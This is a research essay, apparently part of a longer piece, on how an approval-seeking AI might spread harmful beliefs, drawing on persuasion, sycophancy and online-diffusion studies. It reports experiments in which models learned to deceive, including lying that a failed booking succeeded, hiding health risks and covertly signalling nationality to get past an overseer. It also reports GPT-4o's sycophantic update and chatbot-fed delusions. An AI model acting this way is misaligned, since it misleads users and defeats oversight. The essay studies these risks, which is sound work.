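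In the story the user doesn't run the program, but the essay describes what might have happened if they had. Some of the copies notice that they are badly coordinated and write code to fix this, and the collection grows into a powerful system devoted to paperclips. The model never wanted to become an agent. It wrote the program because its training had made it good at answering questions, and the program was a good answer. The essay says that "when you optimize wide enough things hard enough, things break", and it compares the program to the discovery of DNA, which made engineered viruses possible even though it wasn't part of a plan to end the human race.

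If this is right, it isn't enough to show that an AI has no ambitions. But Cohen's principle concerns what the AI is under pressure to do, and in the story it is under pressure to give answers that would work in the world, because the user wants real paperclips, whereas in Cohen's room the reward for an answer depends on the operator's impression of it.

An engineer who can tell whether a design would work will reward designs that do, and a powerful design may bring dangers that nobody asked about. With a question in moral philosophy, the operator can't check the answer against the world, so the search finds whatever is most persuasive. The essay gives no particular reason to think that the most persuasive worldview would also be the most contagious, and it describes what could happen without estimating how often it would. It is a good reason to distrust the inference from "no goals" to "no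 danger", but Dai's worry still depends on a correlation between how persuasive a worldview is and how contagious it is.

### Selection after release

Cohen's principle covers the pressure that an AI applies, but other pressure can begin once its words leave the conversation. Users keep only some of what an assistant writes. They edit and post it, and other people repost only some of those posts. After enough rounds, the ideas in circulation are no longer a random sample of what the AI wrote, although nobody chose that outcome.

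Selection among ideas has three requirements. The AI has to produce different ideas, or different versions of one idea, which a widely used assistant certainly does. Copies have to keep whatever made the original catch on, and that feature has to affect how often people pass the idea along.

Suppose one version in a million gets passed on 1.5 times as often as the rest. Its ratio to the rest grows by a factor of 1.5 each round, so it makes up half of all copies after about 34 rounds. With an advantage of only 1.1, this takes about 145 rounds. Retention is just as important. If a third of the copies lose the feature that makes the version spread faster, its advantage drops from 1.5 to 1 and its share never grows. Whether beliefs pass between people faithfully enough for this kind of selection is disputed.

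The process is easier to study when the copies go back into an AI. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and developers can train new models on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when this cycle repeats. Let p_t(x) be the probability that the model in round t produces output x, and let r(x) be how much users like it. If users choose from a very large number of options, then:

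p_(t+1)(x) is proportional to p_t(x) × e^(r(x))

After t rounds the factor is e^(t × r(x)). Ferbach and colleagues show that this matches the result of training the first model directly to please users, with a strength that grows every round, even though the developers in this cycle only train each model to imitate its data. If users' liking for two outputs differs by 1, the favoured output gains on the other by a factor of about 2.7 per round, so it catches up in 14 rounds even if it starts a million times rarer. With only a few options to choose from, the effect is weaker but in the same direction. The guaranteed gain in each round depends on how much the outputs vary in appeal, so it shrinks as the less-liked outputs disappear, and by the end only the best-liked remain.

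So users' choices can create optimisation pressure that no designer or AI intended. In this example, though, users pick the pictures they like, so the pressure still favours pictures that appeal to the person choosing. The data would have to come from what people share for the pressure to favour pictures that spread.

The model also assumes that tastes stay fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' tastes drift towards whatever the AI produces. If each new model trains only on outputs that users have picked, the system can settle on any single output, and one with a big enough head start will take over. Tastes then shift to match it, so users no longer want anything else. This looks a little like the lasting hold that Dai feared.

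But the head start has to be very large. The theorem guarantees this result only for an output that already makes up more than three-quarters of what the model produces, in a population whose tastes are already close to it. If a strange new idea came out of one conversation, tastes would be drifting towards its more common rivals. Drifting tastes may therefore make it harder for a bad idea to become popular, and harder to remove it once it is.

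Wei and colleagues also find a remedy, which is to mix enough data from a fixed outside source into each round. The system then always settles in the same place, wherever it starts. The amount needed depends on how far users' choices are from random. Even when users choose almost at random, the paper's worst-case bound guarantees this result only if the outputs they pick make up less than about a sixth of the training data. For human beliefs, the nearest equivalent might be regular contact with facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, but that would do little to correct a purely moral mistake.

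Selection of this kind is a serious problem for the claim that nothing picks out the beliefs that spread, but less of a problem for the claim that nothing picks out the *ruinous* ones. People share jokes, recipes and good advice as well as lies. A process that favours whatever people share would favour ruinous beliefs only if more harmful beliefs tended to spread more, and this correlation could also be positive, negative or zero.

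The AI itself can also come under this pressure again. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a second model, which was no longer learning, make the loan decision. They based the first model's reward on that decision instead of an overseer's opinion of each rewritten application. The first model was still myopic, but it again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. A developer who rewarded an assistant for replies that users went on to share would be making a similar change. Even if the assistant optimised only for the current episode, its training would favour replies that spread.

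## How an AI that seeks only approval can change what a user believes

A belief can spread from a conversation only if someone leaves believing it. Most of the careful measurements of this step come from experiments in which researchers told an AI to change people's minds. These experiments show what a conversation can do, but nobody gives the AI in Cohen's room that instruction. Studies of AIs that merely please their users have smaller samples, and the main effect seems to be that users hold more firmly to what they already thought.

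### What an AI can do when told to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled, well-paid human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The partner was a person or an AI, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the whole project, which also included an experiment on charitable giving, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

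The human side had a lot of help. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the proposals, received pay for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some of them later trained with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their own old conversations. The AI still won every comparison:

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
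|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

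When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed (about 55 words per message after a minute and a half, instead of nearly 300 words at once), it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 at full speed. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Whether the claims were true mattered much less. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to suspect their partner of making things up.

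If an AI's persuasive advantage comes from the number of claims it makes, a user who repeats its case to a friend loses much of that advantage, because a person can't present claims as quickly.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, helps separate the possible causes. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same AI. Giving the AI personal information about the participant added less than half a point, and using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Training aimed directly at persuasion had a larger effect on some models. Open models became 2.3 points more persuasive when they drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted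 would be most persuasive. The methods that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

The weak result for personal information is slight evidence against the idea that an AI wins over its operator by finding that person's hopes and blind spots. But these conversations averaged nine minutes, while Dai's estimate assumed long episodes. An AI that had spent a whole day with one operator would have far more information about that person than a short questionnaire provides.

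### From agreeing to acting

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions, which takes more effort than choosing a higher number in a survey. The study involved 14,779 British adults and eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their own name and email address. The researchers counted only completed signatures. In one experiment, people the AI had tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about a neutral topic. In the other, they were 19.7 points more likely.

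The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, neither distinguishable from zero. Filling the conversation with information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

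This is a problem for the story of the converted operator, which requires the same person to change their mind and then act on it. In these experiments, the AI changed some people's minds and got different people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe the actions as fairly undemanding. Giving was undemanding too in the charity experiment from the contest with human persuaders, where the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3% of a £1 bonus and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6%. Nobody has shown that a short chat can get a stranger to give up their evenings for a cause they opposed before the chat.

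### How much of the change lasts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers who ran the contest with human experts surveyed 2,782 of its participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also vanished after four and a half months. This follow-up was not in the researchers' preregistered plan, but it is the longest so far for persuasion by conversational AI.

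Beliefs that matter more to people may change differently. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that dialogues with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, with a follow-up at two months. Costello and others reported in 2026 that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

Most of the effect of a single conversation on an ordinary political opinion is gone within a year. Dai might reply that the average change of 1.9 points is not very reassuring, because an average doesn't show how the change is distributed. Everyone might have moved by 1.9 points, or about one person in 26 might have moved by 50 points and stayed there while everyone else drifted back. Only the second case produces converts, and a chain of persuasion needs only a few to start. It is also unclear whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.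 People who use an assistant every day may hear the same idea many times, while the participants heard it once.

### How training on approval rewards agreement

None of the AIs in these experiments was simply trying to please. To see what approval alone does, it helps to follow how developers turn people's preferences into training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the clearest account. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard name for this kind of training.)

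People first compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a preference model, also called a reward model, so that the score r(y) it gives each reply y reproduces these choices:

P(people prefer y to y′) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Finally, the developer trains the language model to earn high scores without straying too far from how it wrote before. In the ideal case the result is:

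new probability of y is proportional to old probability of y × e^(β × r(y))

Here β measures the optimisation pressure. The formula has the same form as the one for image generators that retrain on the pictures users pick, with β in place of the number of retraining rounds.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and raters prefer a reply that agrees with it to one that corrects it 60% of the time. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all agreeing replies get one score and all corrections another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β, which can turn the raters' mild preference into a strong habit in the model. A model that originally agreed with such users 20% of the time will do so 27% of the time when β is 1, 65% when β is 5 and about 94% when β is 10.

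Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when, among the replies the model would have given before that training, agreement is positively correlated with e^(β × r), where r is a reply's reward score and β is how strongly training favors high scores. When β is small, the condition is that agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. To test this, they added a user's wrong answer to factual questions and had public reward models score 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each question. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they selected harder for high scores, the model agreed more on those prompts and less on the others.

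So approval favours the truth on most of these questions, but they all have known answers, unlike the moral questions that worried Dai. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because a rater who shares the mistake will like seeing it confirmed. The same person does both in Cohen's room and when a user clicks the thumbs-up button in a chat assistant.

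In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it before launch seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead with the release. The company began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished.

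### When approval teaches an AI to persuade

Agreement is the simplest way to please someone, but it doesn't change what they believe. Dai had in mind an AI that leads its operator to adopt a new belief because an operator who holds it will give better rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced something like this on a small scale in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small language model on approval from users simulated by other language models.

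In one scenario, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the AI learned to lie that the booking had gone through. It also learned to raise doubts about the trip, for instance because of the weather. In another scenario, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it, so they rated the AI's later replies higher. The AI learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Although the AI wasn't rewarded directly for changing users' minds, it learned to do so because this raised its ratings within the same short conversation.

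In a scenario modelled on therapy, the researchers made only 2% of the users gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The AI learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Extra safety training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, and filtering the worst conversations out of the training data sometimes led the AI to manipulate users more subtly.

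No human took part in the experiment, and the researchers chose situations in which manipulation would be rewarded. They call the smoking scenario unrealistic. The experiment shows that an AI seeking approval can end up changing a user's mind even if it has no ambitions and isn't very capable. It provides little evidence about how often real users reward being talked into something. The AI found small, local lies that worked, but it didn't come up with anything resembling a worldview.

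OpenAI's response to its own episode addresses only part of this problem. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy in early 2025, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company promised to add one, and to treat problems of honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch even when users seemed happy. These commitments are sensible, but a test that checks whether an AI agrees with a user's mistakes can miss an AI that introduces new ones. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often did no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

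### What an agreeable AI does to real people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often. One set of 2,000 cases came from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases, although the forum's readers had blamed the writer in all of them.

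The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again. In a related experiment, telling people that the advice came from another person instead of an AI did not change its effect on their judgments.

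A longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them or no AI at all. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic AI felt better understood than users of the neutral one and said they were more likely to act on its advice. But they were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral AI, only more certain than people whose AI had challenged them. Some of the effect Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore have come from the comparison AI making people less confident, and not only from the sycophantic AI making them more confident.

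*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found contrary evidence. When people in an experiment tried to discover a hidden rule, the ordinary behaviour of a popular chatbot made them more confident without bringing them any closer to the answer. Both results could be right, because a puzzle is different from a family quarrel.

People seem to want this kind of AI. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to praise its objectivity.

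Sycophancy does not push users toward any particular opinion, and this is its most important feature for Dai's worry. As Shapira and colleagues point out, the same reward can favour agreement with opposite opinions on the same topic. Users who arrive with different odd ideas would each leave more attached to their own. That could be bad for them and for public debate, but it is unlikely to lead everybody to the same bad idea.

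### Letting the AI settle the question

A shared slant, by contrast, pushes every user the same way. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed both what these people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

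*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later pair of experiments with 2,582 people, found the same with autocomplete suggestions. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift, and that suggestions changed people's views more than ready-made arguments did. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Writers accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant had determined which ideas they considered.

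The results show that a user can approve of every sentence an assistant writes and still reach a view they would not have reached alone. The researchers deliberately biased these assistants, so the results don't show that seeking approval would create such a bias.

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, have a name for the general habit. Belief offloading means using something outside oneself to form, keep or revise a belief, as people use a phone to remember numbers. They set three conditions for it:

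1. The AI's output is a real cause of the person's coming to hold the belief.
2. The person then reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. The belief persists and goes on guiding the person in other situations.

In one of their examples, a user asks an AI for help wording a message to a partner. The AI helps, but also says that the partner was inconsiderate. Because of this comment, the user starts an argument with the partner, and then begins to see the rest of the relationship the same way.

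Guingrich and colleagues distinguish offloading from delegation, in which a person has the AI collect the arguments but still decides what to believe. In Cohen's room, an operator delegates by asking for the considerations on both sides of a moral question, and offloads by accepting the AI's answer because it has been right about everything else. The difference is hard for an observer to see, and perhaps for the person too, since people can offload a belief and still feel that they worked it out themselves. Some offloaded beliefs also lead to others, as when someone lets an AI decide which news sources are reliable and then picks up many more beliefs from those sources.

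The paper is conceptual, so it can't show how common any of this is. The persuasion studies partly fill that gap, with strong evidence for the first condition and decent evidence for the second where acting takes little effort. Their evidence for the third is the 1.9 points. But these studies measured opinions after a stranger had argued for them once, and people may hold on longer to a belief they asked for and then used. Guingrich and colleagues also note that most users rely on a few models. If one of these had a slant on a moral question, very many people could offload the same belief at about the same time, without any of them having to convince anyone else.

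### Long conversations and delusions

None of the experiments tested the kind of belief Dai described, a view of the world that someone will rearrange their life around and want others to share. They tested whether people, most of them paid to take part, changed their opinions about a policy or a quarrel. Researchers can't ethically spend weeks trying to convert people to a harmful worldview, so the closest evidence comes from cases where ordinary use of AI has gone wrong.

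*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. A group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with a chatbot left someone highly confident in an outlandish belief.

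The paper models an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, and finds that even this user can spiral into delusion when the chatbot is sycophantic. As a simplified example, suppose a user gives a strange idea a 10% chance of being true and assumes that the chatbot agrees with 80% of true ideas and 20% of false ones. Each time the chatbot agrees, the user's odds that the idea is true go up by a factor of four. After three rounds of agreement the user is 88% sure, and after five, 99%. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, the user has learned nothing about it, and the only error in the user's reasoning was the assumption about how the chatbot behaves.

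This is much closer to a change of worldview than to a shift of a few points on a survey. It also seems to be rare, judging by how few of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs. We can't calculate a rate from the 300 documented cases, because nobody knows how many went unrecorded, and some of the people involved might have developed delusions anyway. But even a rare effect can reach many people. ChatGPT alone had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if one in a million were affected, that would be 500 people.

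Cases like these are strong evidence that a chatbot can give an ordinary person a strange and consuming belief without any plan to do so. It is less clear whether such a person would be good at persuading others, since Torres had cut himself off from the people most likely to listen. Milder flattery may also isolate people, though to a lesser degree. In one of the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants were more inclined to feel that they had already talked the matter through enough after a single chat with a sycophantic AI.

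## How often a persuaded person persuades others

A belief like Torres's can become common after one conversation only if the user convinces other people, those people convince others, and so on for many rounds. Mathematicians call such a chain a branching process, a model that also describes how family names survive or vanish and how a disease spreads from its first patient.

Call the user who gets the belief from the AI a seed, and suppose that every believer convinces R further people on average. R is the reproduction number. One seed leads on average to R believers in the first round, R² in the second and R³ in the third. If R is below 1, the average total, counting the seed, is:

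1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

If R is above 1, each round is on average larger than the last, and growth stops only when believers run out of people to convince.

| R | Average believers from one seed | Chance that one seed takes off | Average believers from a million seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 million |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 10 million |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 100 million |
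| 1.1 | limited only by the population | 18% | limited only by the population |
| 1.5 | limited only by the population | 58% | limited only by the population |
| 2 | limited only by the population | 80% | limited only by the population |

Even at an R of 1.1, a single seed fails about 82% of the time. A chain dies out only if all the chains started by the seed's own converts die out too. Let q be the chance of that, and suppose that the number of people each believer convinces follows a Poisson distribution, which is roughly what happens when someone talks to many people and has a small chance with each. Then:

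q = e^(R × (q − 1))

For an R of 1.1, the probability that the chain dies out is about 0.82. Much of that risk comes at the start, because a third of seeds convince nobody.

People differ a lot in how persuasive they are and how many others listen to them, which makes a single seed even more likely to fail. Suppose one believer in 20 convinces 22 people and the other 19 convince nobody. R is still 1.1, but one seed now dies out about 99% of the time. The rare chain that survives grows very quickly at first.

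In this model, a fanatical first convert makes the chain larger but doesn't affect whether it can keep going. If the user convinces five friends but everyone after that convinces only half a person on average, the total is 1 + 5 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 11 people including the user. The chain can keep going only if the later converts, who heard a retelling and never spoke to the AI, persuade enough others.

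### Many users as many seeds

Most people with a strange new conviction convince few others. In Cohen's room, which holds one operator at a time, it is therefore reasonable to be reassured if the AI has convinced only one person. That is much less reasonable for an assistant that talks to hundreds of millions of people.

When R is below 1, the total number of believers is the number of seeds divided by 1 − R. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the total five times larger, while going from one seed to a million makes it a million times larger. So if an AI gives a million users the same belief and R is 0.9, about ten million people end up believing it, even though every one of the million chains dies out.

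When R is above 1, extra seeds mostly reduce the chance that the belief dies out by luck. At an R of 1.1, ten independent seeds have an 86% chance that at least one takes off, and with a thousand the chance that all fail is negligible. Even in the uneven case, where one seed fails 99% of the time, at least one of a thousand almost always takes off. Extra seeds also make the belief spread sooner. Ignoring the limits of the population, the average total passes a billion after about 190 rounds from one seed but about 50 from a million.

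These calculations assume that all the users get the same belief. If a million users each get a different belief at an R of 0.9, there are still ten million believers, but only about ten for each belief, and no single belief influences society. Flattery tends to produce this outcome, while a slant in the model tends to give many users the same belief. Guingrich and colleagues point out that a new version of a model could also push many people in the same direction at once.

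Variety doesn't eliminate the risk, because more beliefs mean more chances that one is unusually contagious. Suppose that among a million different beliefs, ten have an R of 1.1 and the rest have an R below 1. Each of the ten starts with only one person, but the chance that at least one takes off is again 86%. Whether a million different beliefs are safer than a single shared one depends on how rare the contagious ones are and whether the shared one is among them.

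Developers could learn a lot about this without persuading anyone. They could simulate thousands of long conversations about the same open moral question, with users of different temperaments, and count the distinct worldviews that emerge. If there are only a few, the number of users greatly multiplies the risk. With thousands of worldviews, the risk looks more like many small, separate risks.

### How far things spread online

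The size of R has to come from data. Goel, Watts and Goldstein traced who passed what to whom in seven online settings in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*. The settings included free activities, such as posting a link, and one that cost money. They define a cascade as a starting person and everyone reached through that person.

| What people took up | Cascades that never got past the first person | Average size of a cascade | Implied R |
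|---|---|---|---|
| Posting a kind act on a Yahoo! charity site | 89% | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| Starting a shared video session in a chat program | 73% | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Playing an online puzzle game | 94% | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| Posting a link to a news story on Twitter | 95% | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| Posting a link to a YouTube video on Twitter | 96% | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| Using a Facebook app about friends' political views | 84% | 1.4 | 0.29 |
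| Buying credit for internet phone calls | 92% | 1.2 | 0.17 |

The last column can be calculated from the one before it. Everyone in a cascade except the first person has exactly one recruiter, so the average number of people each member recruited is 1 − 1 ÷ (average size). This figure is below 1 for any set of finished cascades, even an epidemic that infected half the world, because nobody recruited the first person in each cascade. The informative part is how far below 1 it is. A few enormous cascades would have pushed it close to 1, but in these data it never exceeds 0.3.

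Between 94% and 99% of people who took something up were either starting points or one step away from one. There may have been even less persuasion than this, because in four of the settings the researchers inferred influence from a contact having acted earlier, and friends often like the same things without influencing each other.

A study of seven settings could miss something very rare, so *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) covered far more cascades, about a billion on Twitter over a year. Each began when someone posted a link to a video, picture, news story or petition. The average cascade size was 1.3, which implies an R of 0.23. About one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 people, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000. The researchers put the rate of "viral hits" at close to one in a million.

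One in 4,000 is vastly more than the simple model predicts. With an R of 0.23 and numbers that follow a Poisson distribution, a cascade of 100 people would almost never happen, even in a billion attempts. Such cascades happen because some Twitter accounts have tens of millions of followers. A link that most people ignore can still reach thousands if one of these accounts posts it.

Goel and colleagues give the general rule for a random network. Let k be the average number of contacts a person has and σ (the Greek letter sigma) the standard deviation, a measure of how much that number varies. Then an idea can start to spread widely once R passes:

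1 ÷ (1 + (σ ÷ k)²)

The value of R above which an idea can keep spreading is 1 if everyone has about the same number of contacts, but only 0.1 if the standard deviation in the number of contacts is three times the average. It falls because people with many contacts are more likely to hear about an idea and also have more people to pass it to. When the researchers simulated cascades on an artificial network of 25 million people with a few very popular members, an R of about 0.5 reproduced many features of the large cascades they had seen. So an R below 1 is less of a guarantee that an idea will die out than the simple model suggests, at least in a network with a few very popular members.

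Content became popular on Twitter mainly through hubs, accounts that reach many people directly, rather than through long chains of persuasion. Goel and colleagues measured this by calculating the average number of steps between any two people in a cascade. The figure is about 2 if everyone gets the link directly from one account, and it rises as the chain gets longer and more branched. For pictures and videos, the typical figure stayed below 3 even in cascades with more than 10,000 reposts. This makes a widely used AI seem more worrying and its individual users less so, because an assistant that gives millions of people the same idea in private is itself a hub.

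Popular petitions were different, with a typical figure between 7 and 8, which means they travelled through several rounds of people. Of the four kinds of content, petitions are the closest to a belief, since people who post one usually support its cause. The researchers suspect that petitions spread this way because few large accounts post them, but don't show that petitions were any more likely to become popular.

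Documented exceptions to the general rule include an internet chain letter that passed through hundreds of rounds over more than ten years. An analysis of chain letters cited in the Twitter study estimated an R of 0.99. Surveys that pay each participant to recruit the next can also run for many rounds. In both cases people had a reason to recruit others beyond liking the thing itself, since the letter included a request to pass it on and the researchers paid for recruitment. A worldview that makes spreading it a duty would give believers a similar reason. An AI that only wanted a high reward would have no particular reason to include that duty in a worldview or leave it out.

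These data don't measure belief, since people can repost a video without agreeing with it and can hold a belief for years without posting anything. But they give a base rate for how far things spread when somebody likes them enough to share them. Most of them barely spread, and a belief from an AI conversation needs some special feature to spread further.

### Beliefs that need more than one source

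In the branching model, every conversation is a separate chance to convince someone. This is probably about right for a joke or a piece of news. But people often wait until they have heard from several others before making a risky or demanding change, such as adopting a new religion or a new way of farming, a pattern sociologists call complex contagion.

*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment on a new farming technique in 200 villages in Malawi. The technique spread better when the first farmers to learn it were central in the village's social network. The results fit a model in which many farmers need to learn from more than one person before they try the technique.

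If people adopt a belief only after hearing it from more than one source, a lone operator is almost harmless. Nobody in the operator's circle hears the belief from a second source, so it spreads no further. But this protection disappears quickly as more people start out with the belief. Suppose that each person has 20 contacts and needs to hear the belief from two of them. If one person in 1,000 already believes it, only about one in 5,000 others knows at least two believers. If one in 100 believes it, the figure is 1.7%, about 90 times higher. At one in ten, it is 61%. The need for several sources therefore increases the difference between the effect of one user and that of many.

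An AI could also serve as one of the sources. Suppose someone hears a strange idea from a friend and checks it with the same assistant that suggested it to the friend. If the assistant agrees, this will feel like a second, independent opinion, although both came from the same model. The requirement for two sources would then do little to slow the idea's spread. That requirement is seldom absolute anyway, and some people adopt a new practice after hearing about it from only one other person.

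*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports a large experiment in Honduras on how health advice spreads between people who know each other. The researchers mapped the friendships and family ties of 24,702 people in 176 isolated villages. Health workers then visited some households every month for 22 months and taught them about pregnancy and the care of small children. The share of households visited in each village was set at random, from none to all. Two years after the start, the researchers measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and behaviour in everyone, including those no health worker had visited.

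This design is useful because it includes the outcomes that did not clearly change. Of the 117 outcomes, 33 clearly changed among people who received the visits, and 18 among people who did not. Knowledge spread more easily than practices, and whatever was easier for an individual to adopt also spread more easily to others. The effects reached the friends of a visited person's friends, but this took nearly two years of regular teaching in villages where the average household had about eight close connections. More educated people had a larger effect on others.

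Airoldi and Christakis also compared teaching randomly chosen households with teaching friends of randomly chosen households. Teaching the friends worked better because, on average, "your friends have more friends than you do". Nobody chooses an AI's users for their place in a social network, so the people it persuades should be no better connected than users in general. But if an ordinary user convinces a friend, the friend is likely to know more people than the user does.

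The health lessons were true and useful, and professionals delivered them in order to change behaviour. An odd idea from a chatbot would probably not spread better among people who had good reason to doubt it. But a moral idea can be easier to adopt than a health practice, because agreeing that something matters takes no effort until one has to act on it.

### Skills and words that came from machines

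People sometimes learn things from a machine and pass them on. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in the laboratory with 1,155 people, who played a game in which they moved through a network of links, each worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept several early losses to reach the links with the highest rewards. Most people avoid early losses, so they seldom find this strategy.

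The players formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three players in the first generation were programs that had learned the best strategy by practising on 1,000 networks. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation, chose one to learn from and watched that player's moves. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

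In the groups without machines, one of 600 people discovered the strategy. In the groups with machines, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. The strategy survived among the human players through every later generation in nine of the 15 groups. Between 30% and 50% of players in each of these generations could describe the strategy in writing, so many understood it and were not just copying moves.

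This shows that an idea from a machine can outlast contact with the machine, which must be true for Dai's worry to hold. But the idea was a skill, learners could see who scored best, and players earned more if the people who learned from them did well. Brinkmann and colleagues also ran a simulation in which learners copied a random member of the previous generation instead of the best performer. In that simulation, the machines no longer had an advantage in spreading a hard-to-find strategy.

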